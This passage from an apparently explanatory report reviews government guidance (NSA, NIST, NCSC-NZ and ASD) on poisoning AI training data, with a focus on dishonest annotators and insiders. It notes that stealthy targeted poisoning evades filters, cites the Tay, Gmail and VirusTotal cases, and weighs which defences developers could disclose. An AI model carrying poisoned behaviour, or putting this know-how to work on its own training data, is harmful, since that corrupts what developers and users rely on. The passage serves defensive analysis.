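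NSA advises looking for sudden, dramatic changes in performance to tell poisoning from gradual changes in a system's inputs, but targeted poisoning may not cause such changes. In its advice on web data, NSA acknowledges that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against.

NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It cites a proof that, in general, no defence can fully prevent attacks on a chosen group of items, and says that data filters work less well on stealthy attacks. It suggests that developers reduce the risk with access controls, data checks and records of where data came from. It also notes that training on human feedback may draw on many people, which gives attackers an opportunity to poison the data.

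NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it cites are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from what the public sent them, so the attackers did not need to be hired or pass any checks.

Newer guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published in October, recommends prevention over detection for data risks. It advises storing outside data on isolated systems and testing it before use. It also reports that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but its short case study describes no attack through paid annotators.

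AI developers appear to publish little about how they guard against dishonest annotators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. The paper is about employees and contractors with privileged access to internal models, so the admission applies more directly to an engineer who handles delivered data than to an annotator who sees 500 comparisons.

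The same paper proposes that developers report details of their defences against insiders confidentially to regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit a public description. That is a fair reason to keep the details of gold questions and alerts secret, but a weaker one for not disclosing whether a developer verifies identities, assigns work at random or can trace a label to the person who made it, since a poisoner who knew about those controls would still have to get past them.
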